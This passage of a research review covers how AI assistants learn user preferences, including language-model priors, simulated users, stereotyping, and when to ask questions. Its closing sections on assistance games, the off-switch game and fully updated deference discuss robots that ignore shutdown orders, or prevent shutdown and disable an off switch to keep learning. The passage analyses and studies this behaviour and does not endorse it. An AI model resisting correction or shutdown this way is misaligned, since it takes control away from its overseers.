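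The test can't show the full benefit of hard rules either. It measures loss with a linear utility function, so a system gets no credit for respecting an absolute limit that such a function can't express.

### BED-LLM: probabilities from the language model itself

OPEN and GUIDE both describe a user by a list of weights. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) uses text instead. When it recommends films, each hypothesis about the user is a short paragraph describing someone's taste. The paragraph can include exceptions and interactions, for instance that a person likes a violent film only if it is funny.

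The language model writes several of these descriptions and suggests eight multiple-choice questions. It also gives the probability that a person fitting each description would choose each answer. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's information gain. As in the robot studies, this measure excludes uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the user's taste in films, so a question about their favourite ice cream scores zero, however hard the answer is to predict.

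A language model's probabilities are inconsistent, because the joint probability it implies for a description and an answer depends on which it writes first. Choudhury and colleagues start with the description, because the probability of one letter from A to E is much easier to measure than the probability of a whole paragraph.

Their program also checks every description against the user's earlier answers, because language models can produce descriptions that contradict them. In a game of 20 Questions, earlier answers had established that the mystery person was male and associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o mini's suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The program discards any description that gives an observed answer a probability below 0.2. With GPT-4o, it identified 86% of 100 celebrities within 20 questions. It identified 52% without this filter, and 64% when it chose questions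 only by how uncertain the answer was. GPT-4o choosing its own questions identified 45%.

The filter brings back some of the danger of hard constraints, because a mistaken answer can eliminate an accurate description, and every new description has to pass the same test. The program also treats all the surviving descriptions as equally likely, even if some fit the answers much better than others.

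To test film recommendations, Choudhury and colleagues simulated 200 users from real ratings in the MovieLens database. OpenAI's o3 turned each person's ratings into a description, and another language model answered five questions as that person, then rated ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a language model that chose its own questions, most clearly when models from different families played the user and the assistant. Choosing questions only by how uncertain the answer was brought no improvement.

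The language models in the BED-LLM and OPEN experiments are old by late 2026, and newer ones may remember answers and choose questions better on their own. Claude Opus 4.7's competitive results in the portfolio test suggest that this gap has already narrowed.

### What simulated users can show

Researchers have so far tested GUIDE, PEBOL and BED-LLM only on simulated users. With a simulated investor, researchers can measure the loss from any recommendation and repeat the conversation as often as they like. The rebound in GUIDE's loss would have been hard to detect with human volunteers, because they would have had to keep answering questions long after the system had a good recommendation.

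Simulated users have only the preferences that researchers give them. In an additional experiment, Li and colleagues replaced GATE's participants with language models. In the email address task, each simulated user had an exact pattern for valid addresses. By contrast, one real participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". GUIDE could turn a statement like that into a hard rule, and only a test with people can show how often such rules are wrong.

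For articles and email addresses, the simulations still predicted fairly well which methods would work best with people. They failed for the moral questions, where each simulated user had a label such as "Kantian" or "utilitarian". Li and colleagues suggest that one label can't capture the subtleties of human moral reasoning.

Other direct comparisons are more discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models acting as users. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, so AI assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, which is a reason for caution about BED-LLM's film ratings. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated, with human participants, a simulated test of methods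 for learning a person's preferred writing style, and got very different results. One reason was that people often settled for a text that was good enough, which gives a system little information about what they would have liked best.

Studies with people have their own limits. OPEN's participants made 15 choices each, which shows how often the system predicted them correctly but not how much they would have lost by following its advice. The conversation itself may also affect their answers, since people can form preferences while they talk about them. Li and colleagues found no sign of this effect when they compared the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph. Investment advice may be different, because many investors don't think about how much volatility they can accept until someone asks.

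## Travel and shopping surveys: what to assume before the first answer

An assistant that has asked 30 questions can usually recover from a poor starting guess, but at a cold start, before a new user has answered or chosen anything, it has only that guess. The prenatal program took its prior from 51 earlier patients, and GUIDE took part of its prior from a national survey of investors, but a company with a new product has no such records. In *Agentic-Priors*, Bruno Arcanjo, Zhaoxing Li and Sebastian Stein tested whether a language model's general knowledge can supply a prior instead, and estimated how many people a company would have to survey to get one as good.

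### Three sources for a prior

The priors in these surveys are all normal distributions over the user's weights in a linear utility function, with a mean and a spread for each weight. After each choice, the program updates its estimate of the weights using a logistic model of response noise, extended to three or more options.

The uninformed prior gives every weight a mean of zero. In a survey of Swiss travellers, it predicted only 26% of choices correctly, while random guessing would have got 35%. Under this prior, people who enjoy high fares are as common as people who dislike them, so it predicts that options with extreme attributes will be popular.

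Hierarchical Bayes learns the prior from other people's choices. It assumes that each person's weights are a random draw from one population distribution, and estimates that distribution together with everyone's individual weights. A new user then starts from

w ~ N(μ, Σ),

where μ contains the population's average weights, and Σ describes how much the weights vary between people and which of them vary together. As with the prenatal program's correlated utilities, one choice can therefore change the estimates of several weights. The model can also shift μ to suit a user's age, income or other details. Its drawback is that someone must first collect choices from comparable people facing comparable options.

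The third source is a language model trained on a great deal of text about how people travel and shop. It doesn't need data on people's choices, but it has to express what it learned from that text as weights in the utility function.

### Turning francs per hour into weights

Utility has no natural unit, so a language model has little basis for answering a question like "what is this traveller's weight on time?" Arcanjo and colleagues instead ask the model for amounts of money. In the Swiss survey, people chose between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed magnetic train. The prompt describes a traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class. The model then estimates what she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay to take the train or the car instead of Swissmetro if time and cost were identical.

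Suppose the model answers that she would pay CHF 30 to save an hour, and CHF 10 to take Swissmetro instead of the train. The conversion has two steps:

1. Express everything in francs. A franc of cost gets a weight of −1, a minute of travel gets −30/60 = −0.5, and taking the train gets −10.
2. Divide by the standard deviation of the prices in the survey. If that is CHF 50, the weights become −0.02 per franc, −0.01 per minute and −0.2 for the train.

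Now she has to choose between a three-hour train journey for CHF 60 and a 90-minute Swissmetro journey for CHF 100. The train has a utility of −1.2 − 1.8 − 0.2 = −3.2, and Swissmetro has −2.0 − 0.9 = −2.9. With these weights, the logistic model gives her a 57% chance of choosing Swissmetro.

The second step assumes that if two trips are identical except that one is CHF 50 cheaper, everyone takes the cheaper one 73% of the time. This assumption doesn't come from the language model. The prior will therefore underestimate how consistently a traveller who always takes the cheapest fare responds to price.

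These weights become the mean of the prior. Every weight gets the same standard deviation, which is 1 after the program has also rescaled the attributes. The researchers chose this value using a separate group of 100 Swiss travellers. They called Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, once per person. Most of the seven other models they tried gave similar accuracy. Gemma 3 12B gave such implausibly large amounts of money that its prior scored worse than the uninformed prior on two of three datasets, using a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

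### Seven datasets

Each of the seven datasets contains the choices of between 384 and 1,304 people. The London data come from diaries of real trips, and the rest are surveys with hypothetical options. In each dataset, Arcanjo and colleagues set aside 100 people at random and fitted the hierarchical Bayes model to everyone else. For each of the 100, they held back three choices as a test and revealed the rest one at a time.

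The first four columns of numbers show how many test choices each prior predicted correctly before the program had seen any of the person's choices. The last column is explained below.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model, no personal details | Language model with personal details | Hierarchical Bayes with personal details | Surveyed people the language model is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
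| Swiss intercity trips | 26% | 56% | 63% | 70% | 10 |
| London trips | 22% | 47% | 62% | 78% | 18 |
| New cars, US | 34% | 57% | 52% | 64% | 7 |
| New cars, China | 36% | 45% | 44% | 50% | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 49% | 56% | 54% | 66% | 18 |
| Beer, US | 35% | 41% | 48% | 54% | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51% | 66% | 63% | 75% | 12 |

When the language model had personal details, its prior beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains arose partly because the uninformed prior, oddly, did worse than chance on Swiss and London trips. Hierarchical Bayes led on every dataset, though on beer only when it had the personal details.

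The advantage in accuracy over the uninformed prior disappeared after a single observed choice for London trips, electric cars and beer. For Swiss trips, US cars and credit cards, a lead of 2 to 4 points remained at the end.

### How many people is a language model worth?

To measure how much the prior helps, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the hierarchical Bayes model to random surveys of different sizes and looked for the size at which it began to predict better than the language model. They scored both by log-loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3.

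By this measure, the language model's prior was about as good as one built from the survey answers of between 6 and 40 people. By accuracy alone, it matched the answers of at most about six people on every dataset except beer, where the estimate was 65 people, with an interval from 19 to 432. Even a modest pilot survey would therefore usually give a better prior.

The figure for Chinese car buyers is misleading. The language model's prior had a slightly worse log-loss than the uninformed prior for those buyers, so it was arguably worth nothing. It still beat surveys of up to six people because hierarchical Bayes models fitted to so few people were far too confident. The number of people a model is worth also depends on the purpose. For surveyors who want to estimate an average opinion, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) calculates how many simulated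 answers they can use before their estimate looks more precise than it is, and treats that number as the model's worth in people.

A small survey is so effective because it quickly reveals the average weights, which the language model has to guess. Swapping the means and spreads of the language model's prior and the hierarchical Bayes prior showed this. Before any choices, giving the language model's prior the spread from hierarchical Bayes changed its accuracy by at most two points, so most of the gap between the priors came from the means. The spread mattered later, because knowing which preferences go together lets a program learn more from each choice. After 11 credit card choices, the language model's prior reached 71% accuracy with its own spread and 77.5% with the one from hierarchical Bayes, close to the full hierarchical model's 78%.

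### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can also supply the spread of the prior. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) rephrases a request in 100 ways, asks the model each time for a mean and standard deviation for every weight, and mixes the 100 resulting bell curves into one prior. The method was designed for medical prediction. In a study of people with dementia, it helped a model that detects urinary tract infections from home sensors reach its peak accuracy 220 days sooner, after about 15 labelled examples.

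AutoElicit was less reliable for predicting people's choices. Arcanjo and colleagues adapted it to their datasets and found it more accurate than their own method on Swiss trips but less accurate on London trips, electric cars and beer. Its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets. On four of those six, it predicted more choices correctly than the uninformed prior, so it was probably too confident in the predictions it got wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoElicit, which was not built for such data and leaves the general appeal of options like cycling or driving at a default value.

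The researchers also tried to get a spread for their own prior from the language model, using the Swiss data. They first asked it for a plausible range for each amount. Then they asked for the amounts eight times and used the variation between the answers as the spread.

| Spread of the prior | Accuracy before any choice | Accuracy after six choices | Log-loss before any choice | Log-loss after six choices |
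|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges stated by the model | 67% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 55% | 73% | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Variation between eight answers | 70% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Same fixed spread for every weight | 63% | 72% | 0.85 | 0.62 |

With the two narrow priors, the program made the best first predictions but then learned very little. The stated ranges had to be about 16 times wider before it learned as fast as it did with the fixed spread. Repeating the question didn't help because the variation between answers came from randomness in how the model generates text. The model can give the same answer eight times even when it has almost no information about this particular traveller.

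### An unusual traveller

Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay CHF 30 to save an hour, when she would pay CHF 60. If a faster train saves an hour and costs CHF 40 more, an assistant relying on that estimate would book the slower one, leaving her the equivalent of CHF 20 worse off.

Suppose each answer she gives is like a noisy reading of her true value, with a standard deviation of CHF 15. If the prior has a standard deviation of s, it counts for as much as k = (15/s)² answers. After n answers that average CHF 60, the assistant's estimate is

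(30k + 60n) / (k + n).

| Number of answers | Estimate with a broad prior (s = 15, k = 1) | Estimate with a narrow prior (s = 3, k = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CHF 30 | CHF 30 |
| 1 | CHF 45 | CHF 31.2 |
| 5 | CHF 55 | CHF 35 |
| 13 | CHF 57.9 | CHF 40.3 |

The assistant books the right train after one answer with the broad prior, but needs 13 answers with the narrow one. Because the spread s is squared, halving it makes the prior four times as hard to overturn, and a spread 16 times too narrow makes the prior 256 times as hard.

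In practice, the assistant might never ask those 13 questions. Under the narrow prior, the probability that she would pay more than CHF 40 is about 1 in 2,300, so the value of information is close to zero and the assistant books the slow train immediately. Under the broad prior, the probability is 1 in 4.

A broad prior can also cause mistakes. If a typical traveller would in fact pay CHF 30, a single unlucky answer leads an assistant with the broad prior to book the wrong train about 9% of the time, while one with the narrow prior almost never does. The narrow prior is better for users who resemble the language model's guess, which is why its first predictions looked so good in the Swiss data.

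### When the prior is worse than nothing

*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of bad priors on contextual bandits, programs that learn while they recommend. In each round, the program picks an option, gets feedback on whether it was right, and adjusts its weights. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) had proposed first training such a program on choices generated by a language model simulating a user, which reduced early mistakes by 14% to 20%.

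Bayley and colleagues reversed some of the simulated choices to see how many could be wrong before using them led to more mistakes. The table shows the results for a survey in which 1,970 Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, with GPT-4o simulating the users. Positive numbers mean that the program made fewer mistakes than one that started from nothing.

| Simulated choices reversed | With 1,000 simulated choices | With 10,000 simulated choices |
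|---|---|---|
| None | +7.8% | +11.5% |
| 30% | +4.2% | +7.5% |
| 40% | +2.2% | +3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

More simulated choices make the program more confident, which helps a little when those choices are right but does much more harm when they are wrong. Replacing simulated choices with random ones was much safer and never made the program worse than starting from nothing, because random errors don't all shift the weights in the same direction.

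Priors built from simulated choices can also increase mistakes when no one has deliberately corrupted them. In a survey about holiday destinations, choices simulated by Qwen 3 led to 1.4% to 2.5% more mistakes than a cold start, while those simulated by GPT-4o led to 1.7% to 3.8% fewer. These differences are small, but choosing a holiday destination is an ordinary consumer decision of the kind an assistant would handle.

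To explain when a prior helps, the researchers define its error as

B₀ = √((w₀ − w\*)ᵀ A₀ (w₀ − w\*)),

where w₀ is the prior's mean, w\* is the true set of weights, and A₀ measures how much evidence the prior claims to have about each combination of weights. An error therefore counts for more where the prior is confident. In the example of the unusual traveller, both priors are wrong by CHF 30, but B₀ is five times as large for the narrow one. The theory favours using the prior if B₀ is smaller than the corresponding error of a program that starts with every weight at zero. This compares upper limits on the number of mistakes, so it is a good guide rather than a guarantee.

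Within each of the three surveys, ranking the four language models by estimated B₀ gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness. But estimating B₀ requires real people's choices, so a company would have to run a pilot survey to find out whether a language model could replace one. It may have to run another if the model is updated, because simulated choices from an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo worked noticeably better than those from the version used in the main tests.

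*Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) proposes checking the language model during use instead. After each real choice, the model predicts how much the user would have liked the options the program didn't pick. The program weights these predictions by how well calibrated the model has been, and reduces the weight as real data accumulate. The method helps in domains where the language model has relevant knowledge, but can hurt when the model can't interpret the features.

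### Learning which preferences go together

If a developer has some population data, the correlations between preferences may be the most valuable part of it. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* with an assistant that has to explain something in the style a user prefers. Each task had 15 possible preferences, such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples, and each simulated user cared about only two to four of them.

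Their system, CAPE, learns from complete profiles of other users which of these preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user five questions and infers their remaining preferences. In one example, a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, so CAPE infers that they may prefer formality and asks about formal definitions next. A user who welcomes a conversational tone gets a question about humour instead.

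The researchers scored the final explanations on a scale where 0 means a generic answer and 100 means an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Assuming the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5. CAPE asked five questions and averaged 80.8 across four subjects, only about five points higher. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions averaged 68.5, about seven points below asking nothing, partly because it tended to ask everyone the same questions.

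When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, asking extra questions worked barely better than assuming the population average. Choosing the questions cleverly mattered less than the correlations did, saving about one question compared with asking at random. The users were simulated and perfectly consistent. CAPE's inference would work badly for someone who dislikes both chattiness and formal definitions. The researchers recommend telling users when an answer relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inference.

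### Stereotypes

A prior based on someone's age, gender or nationality is a stereotype. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked seven language models to predict 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Adding a demographic profile made five of the models more accurate on average. But in 81% of cases, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. Another real person's answers, picked from the same group, would be closer about 50% of the time.

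This comparison is too strict for an assistant. If it knows only someone's age and education, its best guess is a typical member of that group, who will be less distinctive than a real person. When simulated conversations replaced the profiles, GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32%. But its predictions also became less accurate than they had been with no information about the person, so it was probably not treating people as individuals. It matters more whether the assistant drops a stereotype once it has evidence about the user.

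Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, found that telling a language model a user's gender or age may not improve its recommendations. They gave three models a user's history of films or music and asked for recommendations, then added only a sentence stating the user's gender, age or both. The recommendations changed more than when the researchers reworded the request, and they moved towards items popular with that group for every model and both datasets. A program that moved such items back down the list reduced this shift by 62% on average. It also increased the share of users who got at least one relevant item in the top 20, although another measure of ranking quality fell slightly. At least some of the stereotyped recommendations had therefore displaced better ones.

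A prior can be biased even when it leaves out personal details. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) reports that language models favour Western content when the prompt mentions no culture. Capstick and colleagues suggest using an uninformed prior for any feature that could introduce unwanted bias. This protects users from a wrong assumption, but the assistant has to ask them more questions.

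Results on the seven choice datasets suggest that omitting demographics may often have little effect on accuracy. Personal details made the language model's prior more accurate on only three of them, and significantly less accurate on credit cards, where the details were just age, gender and income. The biggest gain was for London trips, where the details included whether the person had a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass. For beer, they included what the person usually drank and paid. Arcanjo and colleagues didn't test these facts separately from age and gender, but having a driving licence is much more direct evidence than either that someone is likely to drive.

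## Chat assistants: when to ask, act or leave the decision to the user

Someone who asks a chat assistant to "plan three days in Lisbon" leaves out most of the information needed to choose between plans. A general-purpose assistant gets a different kind of task with every request, so it nearly always faces a cold start. It can ask for the missing details, guess them, or leave the decision to the user.

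### What a question costs

Users often leave details out because typing them isn't worth the effort. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, build a simple model of this tradeoff. A request has n unstated yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the others, and gets B of its guesses wrong. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B.

In the model, answering a question burdens the user exactly as much as getting one preference right benefits them. A question is therefore only worthwhile if its answer also improves the guesses about other preferences. An answer can do this because users come in two types with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their type on any given preference with probability p.

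Suppose a city has ten expensive attractions. Half of all visitors are luxury travellers, who have a 90% chance of wanting to see any given attraction. The other half are budget travellers, for whom the chance is 10%.

| Questions asked | Expected wrong guesses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 6.14 |

Asking one question is best. A second can't improve the remaining guesses. If the two answers agree, the assistant keeps its guess about the visitor's type, and if they disagree, both types are equally likely again and it has no reason to switch. A third answer can change the guess, but not often enough to justify two more questions. If visitors depart from their type more than a third of the time, even the first question isn't worth asking.

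The policy that is best on average can serve people with unusual tastes badly. If 90% of visitors are luxury travellers, the assistant maximises average utility, at 8.2, by asking nothing and including all ten attractions. A luxury traveller then gets 9 on average, but a budget traveller gets only 1. Including five of the attractions would give both types an average of 5. Park and colleagues show that an assistant designed to reduce inequality should sometimes hedge like this. It should often ask more questions too, but only up to a point. If the sole aim is to help the worst-off user, questions are useless in the model, because a user's tastes could always be the opposite of every remaining guess, leaving them with a utility of zero.

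They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. When each question reduced utility by 0.3, asking four gave the highest average utility, but with a strong aversion to inequality it was best to ask all ten. That last result depends on the assistant always guessing the most likely answer. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed that nobody liked anything would be wrong about two kinds for every person. Everyone would get a utility of 8, more than the 7 they get after ten questions. That guess would not help anyone choose sushi, so the number of correct preferences is a poor measure of how good the decision is.

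Park and colleagues say that many chatbots now ask for missing details, and they reproduce a ChatGPT conversation as an example. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether chatbots ask at the right time. A chatbot that asks about everything it doesn't know will ask too many questions.

### Asking when the answer doesn't matter

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when missing information matters. Each task, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting, has one gap or conflict. If some option is acceptable however the gap is filled, the model should choose it. If no option is acceptable in every case, the model should ask the question that would settle the choice. If the requirements contradict each other, no answer about preferences will help, so the model should propose the smallest change that makes the request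 possible.

In one task, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is best.

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | C | A | B |
| 2 | D | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | D | A | C |

Nobody ranks A below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice, so the group should take A. Suppose the model hasn't been told whether resident 1 prefers A or C. A is the best choice either way, so the model should choose it without asking. But if the model hasn't been told whether resident 1 prefers A or B, it has to ask. If resident 1 prefers B, then A is their last choice, and B is the apartment that nobody ranks below third.

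Pairing the tasks this way can expose a model that asks whenever something is missing. The table shows the results on 4,320 tasks, half of which called for immediate action.

| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct | Errors when it should act | Errors when it should ask or propose a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
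| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

A fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 83.5% of its decisions right, counting unfinished answers as wrong. The three models in the table mostly erred by asking for information they didn't need or by proposing changes to requests that were already possible.

A more explicit prompt reduced these errors. On a subset of the tasks, Li, Lin and colleagues first specified what each kind of answer had to contain, then also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. Claude's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% with the first change and to 94.2% with both. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and then to 97.6%. The request for evidence probably helps because it makes the model compare the best options before it decides whether to ask.

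The benchmark sets a stricter standard for acting than a rule based on the value of information would. The assistant must ask whenever the answer could change the best choice, however small the difference, and the user's time is not taken into account. In the hotel example, after the user has said "A" rather than "C", the assistant would still have to ask "A or B?", although the answer is worth only about 0.007. A model that skipped such questions would score lower on the benchmark but serve its users better. The tasks also state preferences as complete rankings with one precise gap, whereas a real request rarely makes clear what is missing.

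### Keeping what a conversation teaches

An assistant that remembers earlier answers can ask fewer questions next time. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, present CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into a list of written rules:

1. A language model reads examples of requests the user might make, without being told the user's choices. It looks for attributes that differ between the options and that the conversation hasn't covered, such as whether a drink is hot or cold.
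2. It asks about these attributes until it judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit on the number of questions.
3. It writes the rules, which the assistant then applies to new requests.
4. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, CLIPR can ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well on the decisions made since the last accepted change.

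In three sets of household tasks with simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred option 83%, 67% and 48% of the time. GATE, which uses only the transcript, did so 64%, 60% and 34% of the time. Rules written by one language model often worked well when another applied them, so a user might be able to change assistants without answering the questions again.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried three systems on choices about food and drink. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five open-ended questions, while CIPHER learned from continual corrections.

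| Test choices | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE was statistically significant only for the familiar choices. Participants rated CLIPR as less effortful and less frustrating than the other two, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

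People can read and correct such rules more easily than a list of weights. But a rule can distort an answer, as when one participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m. and CLIPR wrote "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". Everyday use may also take more effort than reported, because to track its accuracy CLIPR needs the user to accept or reject every decision and to name the right option after a mistake. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same, so the system is designed to fix mistakes in its rules, not to follow changes in taste.

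### Assistance games

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can ask questions to improve its decision. Some AI safety researchers think that the same uncertainty could also give an AI system a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines what is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot starts with a prior over them and learns from what the human does. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, and neither has to be added as a separate goal. Finding the best strategies for both is a planning problem in which the preferences are hidden, like Boutilier's POMDP for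 choosing questions.

In one of their examples, a human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands this to mean the human values the two almost equally will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. The methods in the earlier cases would misinterpret this human's choice, because they assume that people choose what they like best, not what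 will teach the robot most.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, applies this framework to human correction of a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. A travel assistant's equivalent options are to book a non-refundable hotel, do nothing, or ask for approval.

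Suppose the booking is worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if they don't, and not booking is worth 0. The assistant thinks the probability that the user wants it is q.

| q | Book now | Ask, if the user never errs | Benefit of asking | Benefit if the user errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.40 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
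| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −0.50 |

Asking can't make things worse if the user never errs and the question doesn't burden them. The user approves the booking when its utility U is positive and refuses it otherwise, so asking has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. If the assistant decides without asking, the expected value is max(E[U], 0). This is never higher, because the assistant has to make the same choice whatever U turns out to be, while the user can choose according to U.

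The benefit shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain, and once users can err, it eventually becomes negative. At 99%, the assistant should book without asking, since the user is more likely to refuse a good hotel by mistake than to save the assistant from a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They use the logistic model of response noise for the human's mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

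Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when approval depends more strongly on what the action is worth. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

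Increasing a robot's uncertainty can make it defer more, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In simulations, robots with more uncertainty than the evidence justified produced less value for users, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. Overconfidence also reduces value. Suppose the assistant assigns a 99% probability to the user wanting the hotel, but the true probability is 80%. If users err 5% of the time, the assistant will book at once and achieve an average value of 4.0, although asking would have achieved 7.4.

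These results hold only if the human's behaviour reflects their utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, a robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about their utility, which a system that predicts a single utility function can't do. The paper also shows that people who must choose between options they can't compare will appear irrational, because they may choose differently each time. An assistant that never allows the answer "I can't compare these" could therefore come to trust its user's corrections less than it should.

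### When the model is wrong

The assistant in the hotel example was overconfident and could still have learned from more answers, but a mistake in the model itself can make corrections useless. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so the risky action seems to be worth either 2 or 54.

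A faulty robot always takes the risky action, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. If the human orders it to shut down, it treats the order as evidence about which half the human belongs to, but it continues because it expects to do better that way in either case. As a result, the human loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human would do better not to use the robot.

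The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. If the designers make the robot always obey the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action, stop any robot that doesn't take it, and get an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the places where the shutdown order works.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a broader objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI may do better to prevent its shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can about their preferences, and then act on what it has learned than to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If it guesses or makes half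 of each, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. It prefers letting people switch it off to guessing if they would achieve more than half, by its own measure, when they carry on by themselves. But if it can keep running and find out which they want, it expects to achieve everything.

This would be harmless if the AI ended up with people's true preferences. If its model doesn't include them, it will become confident in the wrong preferences and have no further reason to listen. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. Making human behaviour seem uninformative to the AI doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then has no reason to expect people to do better than it would. "The Off-Switch Game" had already conceded part of this, noting that if the robot can learn about the human in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information,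 and then decide for itself.

### Can the model stay correctable?

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games, replied in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal a probability of zero, and that designers shouldn't use such a prior. He added that people might also object to the AI continuing to observe them, so an uncertain AI has a reason to ask permission to do so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. And if the AI's utility function is close enough to the true one to give people 99.9% of the possible benefit, he argued, they will probably still be far better off than without its help.

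Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to settle on something far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule, which would make the AI do the right thing, wouldn't make it let people correct a mistake in the rule.

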